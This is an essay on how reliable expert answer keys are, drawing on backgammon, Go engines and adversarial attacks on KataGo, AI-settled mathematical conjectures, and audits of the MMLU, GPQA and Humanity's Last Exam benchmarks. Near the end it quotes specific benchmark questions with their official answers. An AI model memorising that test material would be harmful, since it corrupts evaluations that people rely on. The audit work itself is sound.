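The best play can also depend on the match score. A player who needs four more points against an opponent who needs three gains 0.039 from slotting with a 2-1, according to eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away*. If losing a gammon would be especially damaging, the split is better, according to GNU Backgammon's figures. A test question that leaves out the score may therefore have no single right answer.

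When newer programs agree on a move, they don't always provide independent evidence for it. *PureTD* describes two recent programs, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN, whose developers first tried self-play. When progress stalled, they trained their networks on GNU Backgammon's evaluations, using 22.5 million positions for Backgammon-NN. If these programs also slot with a 2-1, they may only be reproducing GNU Backgammon's choice, much as Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games. *PureTD* also mentions two programs that reached superhuman strength through self-play, and their rollouts would be a better check on the 2-1.

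## Go: predicting professional moves and winning games

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind did for Go what Tesauro had done for backgammon, comparing a program trained on human games with one trained by self-play. This time the researchers also measured how often each program predicted experts' moves. The one trained on human games predicted them more often but played worse.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by occupying all the empty points next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer can work through all the positions, so testers must rely on game results and the analysis of strong programs.

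### Two networks of the same design

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves and had then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

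1. A neural network takes in the board position and gives each possible move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. Guided by these first guesses, the program searches through 1,600 continuations, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The moves it ends up favouring are usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.
3. The program plays one of the favoured moves and repeats the process until the game ends.
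4. It adjusts the network so that the first guesses come closer to the moves the search favoured, and the estimates come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design on amateur games from an online server. It learned to predict the move a person had played, rather than the moves a search favoured. They then tested the networks on professional games. In the last column, a perfect score is 0, and a network that always gave both players an even chance would score 0.25.

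| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The larger version then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had begun its training on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

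A test with professional moves as its answer key would have ranked the human-trained network first, five percentage points ahead of the network that beat it. As Lang and Smith pointed out about chess, such a test gives no credit for a move that is better than the expert's or equally good. It also favours a network trained on human games, which can better predict which of two equally good moves people usually choose. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from better moves and how much from knowledge of human habits, so they don't mean that professionals made mistakes in 5% of positions.

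The same professional games rank the networks correctly when the networks are scored on predicting who won. This comparison is less clean, because the human-trained network's training gave little weight to predicting winners. The paper's text also says the human-trained network predicted winners better, but its table of errors shows the opposite.

The prediction test used the networks alone, but the programs also searched ahead during games. Even so, in another experiment, accuracy at predicting professional moves was a poor guide to playing strength. AlphaGo had used one network to choose moves and another to predict the winner. Merging them made the predictions of professional moves slightly worse but raised the program's rating by about 600 points, enough to win about 97% of games against the old design. Part of the gain came from faster computation.

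Among similar programs, the stronger ones can still agree with experts more often, as the stronger of the two self-play networks did. But agreement with experts can be nearly useless for judging an original move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in one game against Lee.

### The early 3-3 invasion

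Go players learn standard corner sequences from books and teachers. Many games begin with a stone on the star point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally behind that stone, and take the corner. In return, the invaded player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that players had long thought the textbook sequence for this invasion unsuitable for the opening because it gave the invaded player too valuable a wall.

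AlphaGo Master invaded early in two of its 60 games against professionals. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, said in a commentary for the American Go Association that this was shocking because it was common knowledge among professionals that invading so early was bad. In 50 later games that AlphaGo played against itself, Redmond counted about 40 early invasions.

AlphaGo left out the last two exchanges of the textbook sequence, four moves that secure the corner but also strengthen the wall. *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017) calls these exchanges a blind spot of Go theory, because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically.

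The experts may well have been right about the sequence in their books. Lin reported that players still thought the wall far better than the corner if both sides played all the moves. But the experts mistakenly rejected the invasion altogether because they had not considered stopping early. People who write an answer key can make the same mistake even if they correctly judge every option they consider, because they may overlook a better one.

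Professionals soon developed the early 3-3 invasion further. Li Zhe argued that it takes away the star-point stone's base, so the wall may become a target, and he invaded on the seventh move of an official game. The world champion Ke Jie then used the invasion in almost every official game and went on a winning streak. A writer for the American Go Association remarked that a year earlier any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for invading so soon. By 2021, both professionals and amateurs were playing it, according to Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021).

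Ke Jie's streak is weak evidence for the invasion, since the best player in the world wins most games anyway. AlphaGo Zero's training is somewhat better evidence, because the program learned without seeing any human games and at one stage played the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence. It later played a new variation more often.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and many of the basic ideas that players teach. Ke Jie therefore exaggerated when he said, after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, that computers had shown humans were "completely wrong" about Go, a remark recounted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The version that beat him was also far from perfect, losing 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later.

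Changes in the first moves were smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The distribution of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and Beheim calls AI's effect modest and short-lived. Players may still have kept the new openings after the rate fell, and most 3-3 invasions come after the first two moves, so this analysis misses them.

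Beheim also describes how one person's opinion can become a consensus. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had grown popular and had a respectable record. Professionals soon stopped playing it.

### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

To find out whether professionals had improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, and judged them with KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human:

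decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives the player a 55% chance of winning after its own choice and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97%.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose sequence first became new at move 10 scored 50.

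Decision quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, and then rose quickly. Moves that weren't novel improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average. That is small for a single move, but the same gain on each of 30 moves would add up to about 18 points. Novel moves improved more, by about 1.1 points, going from 0.6 points worse than other moves to only 0.1 points worse. Players also left known sequences earlier.

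The quality of professional moves stayed roughly flat before 2016, which suggests that decades of study can change which moves are fashionable without improving play much. The quality of the first ten moves even seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen. Shin and colleagues speculate that players may have found better openings and abandoned them without seeing their value.

Players could have improved by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for gains that memory could not easily explain. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and among moves 21 to 50, when almost every game is in a position the players have never seen. Novelty still increased when the researchers added 600,000 moves from computer games to the earlier record, so that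 copies of those moves no longer counted as new.

*PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that professionals matched the program's moves far more often after 2016, but mainly in the first 50 moves. Copying therefore probably explains part of the improvement. Access to the programs does seem to have mattered. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players who couldn't use them did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

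All these measures of quality depend on a program's judgement, so a professional who learned one of KataGo's mistakes would score higher for it. Results between professionals can't show whether they have all improved, because each game still has a winner and a loser. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than professionals that most of the moves it prefers are probably better than theirs.

A newer study also suggests that some changes in professional play began before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to measure how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence began to rise after 2008, when Go programs much weaker than AlphaGo were making progress. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the peak.

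### A problem that a superhuman program misread

In 1713 Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of a Japanese Go school, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of 183 problems for his best students. Many players consider number 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board, and the solver must find the best play for both sides. The result depends largely on a race between large groups to capture each other, in which one extra move can decide the game. The race is connected to a rare formation in one corner, called a hanezeki, in which the two sides' stones hold each other in check.

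The Japanese professional Fujisawa Hideyuki first published the problem in 1982, with a solution worked out with a study group. Cheng Xiaoliu, another professional, offered improvements in a 1988 book and returned to the problem in 2010. Three amateurs, Thomas Redecker, Joachim Meinhardt and Harry Fearnley, later spent years checking these solutions.

They found several mistakes, which they explain in Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *New Story Line 2022* (2022). Near the end of the main line, Fujisawa had White continue the capturing race when a move inside the corner formation was better. In the endgame, Fujisawa also filled worthless points before valuable ones, though this didn't change the result of that solution. Both professionals had apparently overlooked two useful moves for Black. Fearnley found an ordinary-looking endgame move, and Redecker found a clumsy-looking move called a guzumi that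 gives Black's large group more time in the race.

The amateurs were much weaker players than the professionals they corrected. One of them, who posts online as Cassandra, is ranked 1 kyu, one step below the lowest amateur dan grade. But they had far more time, and several professionals helped them. By 2017 their best line had Black winning by 3 points.

Jane Street, the trading firm behind the KataGo project, reported in 2019 that every earlier program had failed almost completely at the problem, including the ordinary version of KataGo, which was already superhuman. The programs missed many of the key moves because the shapes on the board are so unusual, and the general knowledge they had learned from normal games was too imprecise for the capturing race.

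KataGo's developer therefore trained a copy of the program on this one problem for a week:

1. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which helped the program keep its general skill.
2. Of the games based on the problem, about one in six began from the original position. The rest began from positions in the human solutions or in lines that KataGo had come to prefer.
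3. The developer did not tell the program which moves people thought best.
4. Each game used a points handicap that made the position roughly even, by KataGo's own estimate. Every point could then decide who won, so the program had to learn to maximise its score.

According to Cassandra (2019), in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, and the developer's replies there, KataGo spent part of the week favouring a different fight for Black that wrongly seemed to win easily. It rated this fight so highly that, when playing White, it avoided the corner formation altogether and often lost by 5 to 10 points. It eventually found White's refutation, but began to recommend Redecker's guzumi only in the last two days or so, so an amateur had understood the move before the program recommended it.

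By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising moves people had found and added three of its own, all for White. The first was a capturing threat on the left side that works at only one moment, and it cut Black's winning margin from 3 points to 1. The second, an ugly move near the centre, made the game a tie. KataGo estimated that the third would let White win by 1 or 2 points. The amateurs had considered the first move but gave up on it after trying it at the wrong moments.

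The amateurs later trained KataGo on the problem for 11 months. In February 2022 they announced a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by 1 or 2 points, depending on an assumption about how the position arose. KataGo found this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training, including attempts to make the program explore alternatives, did not change the line. On their website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, they write that the problem has "potentially been solved" but warn that a crucial move may still be missing.

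That caution seems right. KataGo's answer stayed stable for seven months, which is stronger evidence than the week in 2019 when it changed repeatedly, but a program can settle on a wrong answer. KataGo also did not work independently of the human experts, since many of its early practice games began from positions in their solutions. Cassandra thinks that neither the amateurs nor any program would have had a chance without Fujisawa's work. Still, people can follow the line and look for improvements, and the new moves are specific enough to try to refute.

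### Opponents that find the blind spots

Problem 120 is an extreme case, since its shapes would hardly ever arise in a normal game. But an opponent can also steer an ordinary game towards positions that a program evaluates wrongly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and these programs won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

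These attackers don't play Go well, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat them easily. They provoke KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, so a second strong program may share the first one's weakness. Human experts also learned to carry out the attack by themselves.

Most of the reliable attacks involve a group of stones that forms a ring. The program fails to notice that the group is in danger until too late, although people can easily learn to see it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

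- **Training on the known weakness.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's self-play training, which protected it well against the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker used a different trick and won 91% against a version from December 2023, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.
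- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any of the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, still beat it 81% of the time at a superhuman setting.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues built a program of professional strength on another network design, and ring-shaped attacks beat that too.

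The defences made some attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply, but they did not teach the program a general rule for judging such groups. Changing the network design didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never have to learn about a danger that neither side creates. Jane Street had already suggested in 2019 that too little exploration in training might explain the blind spots that Problem 120 exposed.

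KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo, so players can't be ranked in a single order of strength. Winning nearly every game against people proves that a program plays better than they do on average in the positions those games produce, but not that any particular move is correct. KataGo's choices would usually make a better answer key than a panel of professionals could write, but in a position with an endangered ring of stones, an amateur could choose the correct move when KataGo doesn't.

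## Mathematical conjectures that experts believed

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is true but have not proved, so a later proof or counterexample shows whether they were right. Such results used to be rare for famous conjectures, but AI systems produced many in 2026. Two well-known conjectures, one about distances between points and the other about polynomial maps, turned out to be false.

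### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points form ten pairs, and at most seven of them can be one unit apart, according to SoylentNews (2026). Mathematicians can't find the exact maximum for large n, so they study how fast it grows as n increases. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

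In a large grid, some longer distances occur more often than the spacing between neighbouring points. Any point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of five spacings. Four are along its row and column, and eight are three spacings away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős chose distances that occur in more and more ways as the grid grows, so the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This is only slightly faster than n, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero.

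Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

### Why experts believed Erdős

OpenAI (2026) says that mathematicians widely believed the unit distance conjecture, and the record from before the disproof mostly agrees. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reports that Erdős consistently thought the conjecture was true. But Erdős also offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. The rest of the evidence is mostly recollection. In the same paper, Noga Alon calls the conjecture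 the common belief, and Timothy Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The paper's introduction says more cautiously that "perhaps most experts" believed it. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the paper's nine authors, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed.

Experts had three main reasons to believe the unit distance conjecture. Nobody had substantially improved on the grid in 80 years. Mathematicians had also proved that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. And Larry Guth and Nets Katz had nearly settled a related question, how few different distances n points can have. The unit distance conjecture would imply the expected answer to that question, so Gowers took their result as a sign that the conjecture was true as well.

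None of these reasons is strong. A false statement can have true consequences, and ordinary distance could be an exception to a rule that holds for most ways of measuring distance. The long failure to beat the grid would be stronger evidence if many people had tried, but Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture. Chess analysts made a similar mistake when they judged endings to be draws because they couldn't find a win.

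### The construction

The disproof starts from the grid and replaces the numbers behind it:

1. Each point of a square grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. After the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, (3 + 4i)/5 is such a difference.
2. Replace these numbers with a richer number system in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one.
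3. Keep the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. There are at most A^f of them, where A is a constant.
4. Find many numbers in the system whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of them to a number from step 3 moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, and often gives another number from step 3.
5. Plot just one coordinate of each number as a point in the plane. The pairs from step 4 are still one unit apart, and there are at least B^f of them, where B is another constant.

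If B is larger than A, n points have at least n^(log B / log A) pairs, and the exponent is above 1. For example, if A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent is about 1.02. The model proved that suitable systems exist with ever larger f but the same A and B. Number theorists already had the tools to show this but hadn't applied them to this problem.

Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why people who tried richer number systems could easily have given up. The natural approach is to choose one system and take ever larger pieces of it. This gives Erdős's original bound whichever system is chosen, so nothing suggests that richer systems help. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and changed the system.

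Small examples would not have suggested that the conjecture was false either. Sawin later showed that the exponent can be 1.014, which means about one percent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains. Ignoring constants, the extra factor of n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until there are more than 10²¹ points. The true maximum could be much higher, since the best proved upper limit is n^(4/3), from 1984. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) describes a stalled attempt to lower that limit, mostly from 2015 to 2021.

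### How mathematicians checked it

Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof there, according to Computational Complexity (2026). They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to check it, and he was soon convinced. The nine mathematicians later wrote a simpler version, only a few pages long, and published it with their comments. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks a longer argument would have been harder to check because people might have been less willing to work through the details.

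The nine names are not nine independent checks, since Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. But two separate teams have translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that one version has 14,831 lines and the other about 33,000. Both take the same two older theorems as given.

Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the construction: serious time for the problem, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, faith in other number systems, and knowledge of a specialised branch of number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, believes that a group with their expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if someone had asked them to look for one. But nobody had any particular reason to ask. Arul Shankar read the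 model's working and found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. The experts' belief had therefore discouraged the work that would have refuted it.

### A map that sends three points to one

A polynomial map turns a point (x, y, z) into a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that two points very close together never land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that such a map must be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map. The coordinates may be complex numbers, in which case a determinant that is never zero must be constant.

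With one variable this is easy to prove. If the derivative is a non-zero constant, the map has the form ax + b, and anyone can reverse it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample with three variables:

- First coordinate: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second coordinate: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third coordinate: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

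To check it, one needs to confirm two things. The determinant must be a non-zero constant, which takes nine derivatives and some multiplication, after which everything cancels except −2. And at least two points must land on the same spot. Here (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the result is

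(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The other two coordinates are 0. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that the conjecture is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

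Others confirmed the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with a separate proof-checking program (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, assessed the counterexample two days after it was announced, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new. He says that it can be verified extremely quickly, but that the map looks like a "massive miracle" when written out explicitly. The Jacobian determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, and all of them have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three coordinates provide only 360 to adjust.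 Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

Tao also gives a less mysterious explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, any of which could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the linear factor's root is distinct from the other two, small changes to the factors won't confuse it with them, so the multiplication is locally reversible. By rescaling the factors and fixing one coefficient of the cubic, Tao turns this into a map between three-dimensional spaces. Surprisingly, three ordinary coordinates can describe the space of factors, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason for this. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) develops another geometric explanation,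 based on the tangent lines of a curve, and uses it to build more examples.

It is less clear how many experts had believed the Jacobian conjecture. According to Aragon's *One Tiny Map*, Steve Smale put it on a list of problems for the twenty-first century, and several people published proofs that failed. Those attempts show that some mathematicians thought it was true, but decades of failure could have made others doubt it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed, and Claude replied that the question was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample. The conjecture was famous and has certainly been overturned, but there is much less evidence of an expert consensus that it was true.

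### Expected results and divided experts

AI also proved conjectures that most experts expected to be true. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians relied on it long before they had a proof, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes a large body of work that holds only if it is true. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved it in 17 million lines of Lean.

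Lean checks the reasoning, but people must still check that the statement it proves is the one they care about. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it was, and that the proof had no hidden assumptions. Checking the statement requires experts to judge what a short statement means, but not whether the hypothesis is true.

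In October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread and focus. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) had put it at the top of a stack of four conjectures, each of which implies the one below. The bottom one is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the size of shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. The magazine reported that mathematicians believed the Kakeya conjecture was true. Local smoothing implies it, so the model's proof confirmed their belief in every dimension.

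Computer scientists had been divided over the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns networks whose points must each be given a colour. A rule on each link fixes the colour at one end once the other is chosen. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can find colours that satisfy more than a tiny share of the rules, even when almost all of them can hold at once. In 2012 Windows on Theory's *Truth vs Proof* said there was no consensus on it. By 2018 a partial proof had convinced Boaz Barak, once a prominent doubter, according to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). OpenAI released a full proof in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

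Later that month, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the hypothesis as widely believed. But an earlier talk abstract, the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, said there was no consensus on it. Accounts written after a surprise can make the earlier belief look stronger than it was, so polls taken beforehand are especially useful.

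### What polls recorded

William Gasarch has polled complexity theorists and others three times on whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The results appear in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*:

| Poll published | Respondents | Not equal | Equal | "Not equal" among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
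| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Among respondents who chose a side, opinion hardly moved between polls. The share of all respondents who said "not equal" rose from 61% to 88%, but the third poll used an online form that offered only yes or no, so the rise is weak evidence of a growing consensus.

The answer can also depend on who counts as an expert. Among respondents who had seriously studied P versus NP, 98% said that randomness doesn't let efficient algorithms solve more problems, compared with 60% of the other respondents. The 2019 poll didn't ask whether respondents believed the Unique Games Conjecture or the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although one respondent, Paul Beame, suggested asking about the latter next time.

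### Why famous reversals give no error rate

Estimating how often experts are wrong about conjectures would require a list of conjectures they believed, compiled before anyone knew the answers. The cases that reach the news are a poor substitute. Erdős alone posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and few of the answers will become famous.

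AI companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. After OpenAI reported solving ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried others without success (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many. An advisory panel that OpenAI set up has since recommended publishing how such problems are selected, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

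Even a complete list of solved problems would probably overstate how often experts are wrong, because false conjectures may be easier to settle than true ones. One counterexample is enough to refute a general statement, while a proof has to cover every case. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, because he could more easily imagine a machine stumbling on a counterexample than finding the major new idea he thought a proof would need. Suppose experts believe 1,000 conjectures and 50 are false. If AI refutes 20 of the false ones and proves 40 of the true ones, experts will have been wrong about a third of the settled conjectures but only 5% of all 1,000.

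In 2018 a post on the blog Computational Complexity said that for some 25 years, the field had seen surprising proofs but no really surprising theorems. That record may make expert opinion look more reliable than it is. If researchers mostly try to prove what they already believe, their mistakes will tend to stay hidden.

It is also unclear what to count, because one result can settle several conjectures. The proof of local smoothing confirmed several related conjectures at once, and a counterexample to Kakeya would have refuted them all. One refutation can also lead to another. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how the unit distance construction inspired people to refute a 1970s conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Some failed conjectures are also consistent with good judgement, since experts who give each of many conjectures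 an 80% chance of being true should expect about a fifth of them to fail.

### A quiz written in January 2026

If a quiz in January 2026 had asked whether the unit distance conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture were true, an answer key based on prevailing belief would have listed all three as true. A system that repeated the experts' opinion would have scored three out of three, while one that gave the true answers would have scored only two. A more cautious key that listed all three as open would have marked every true answer wrong.

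Tests such as FrontierMath avoid this by asking questions whose writers already know the answers. A test can also ask for evidence instead of a verdict. If a quiz had asked for a map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a marker who believed the conjecture could still have checked the three points and given full marks.

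## Exam questions written and checked by experts

People who write exam questions can be wrong about the answers. MMLU, for years a standard exam for language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One group of researchers analysed its errors and published a re-checked version, MMLU-Redux. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes more faults. In one question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it actually rises. Other questions lost their correct option when someone cut the choices from five to four.

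By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, and test makers turned to questions that only specialists could answer. Those questions are harder to check, because few people can solve them and a solution may take hours.

### Two specialists per question

GPQA is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers spent about $120,000 on it and paid specialists nearly $100 an hour on average. Each question went through these steps:

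1. A specialist writes the question and marks the correct option.
2. Another specialist in the same field answers it, and the writer may then revise it.
3. A further specialist answers the revised version.
4. Three people from outside the field try it as well, to show how hard it is for non-specialists.

Across the full set, the specialists who checked the questions chose the listed answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, they explained the mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may have lacked a single correct answer.

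Researchers mostly use GPQA's diamond subset. A question qualifies if both specialists chose the listed answer, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. One of GPQA's creators estimates that between 74% and 100% of the diamond questions are objectively correct, and guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range. The figure is uncertain because a specialist can choose the listed answer for a wrong reason.

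Rough arithmetic supports the guess if the specialists' errors are independent. Suppose 26% of the draft questions are flawed and each question has four options. Each specialist gets 80% of the sound questions right and picks at random on the flawed ones. Each would then match the key 66% of the time, close to the 65% that GPQA reports. Both would match it on 47.4% of all questions by answering sound questions correctly and on 1.6% by guessing on flawed ones, so only about 3% of the questions where both matched the key would be flawed. But if both specialists share the writer's misconception on one flawed question in five, that figure rises to 12%.

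A physics question shows how a fault can survive expert review. Its writer misused a technical term and gave a wrong coefficient in the listed answer. One specialist answered it incorrectly, then agreed that the listed option was right and noted that it could be found by elimination. The next specialist caught the misused term, but the schedule allowed no revision after that. A physicist who later wrote to the exam's makers could still tell which option the writer meant. A strong model can presumably do the same, so errors in the answer key limit scores less strictly than they would if nobody could predict them. Gains above the stricter limit partly measure skill at guessing what question writers get wrong.

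### Five minutes per question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project run by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 public questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Before submitting a question, a writer had to test it on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Writers made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that went to reviewers with graduate degrees. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

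In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent, Crow, and independent specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

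One of the questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, so a model that named a gas found in nature would have been marked wrong. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Papers on the noble gases in terrestrial matter don't include it.

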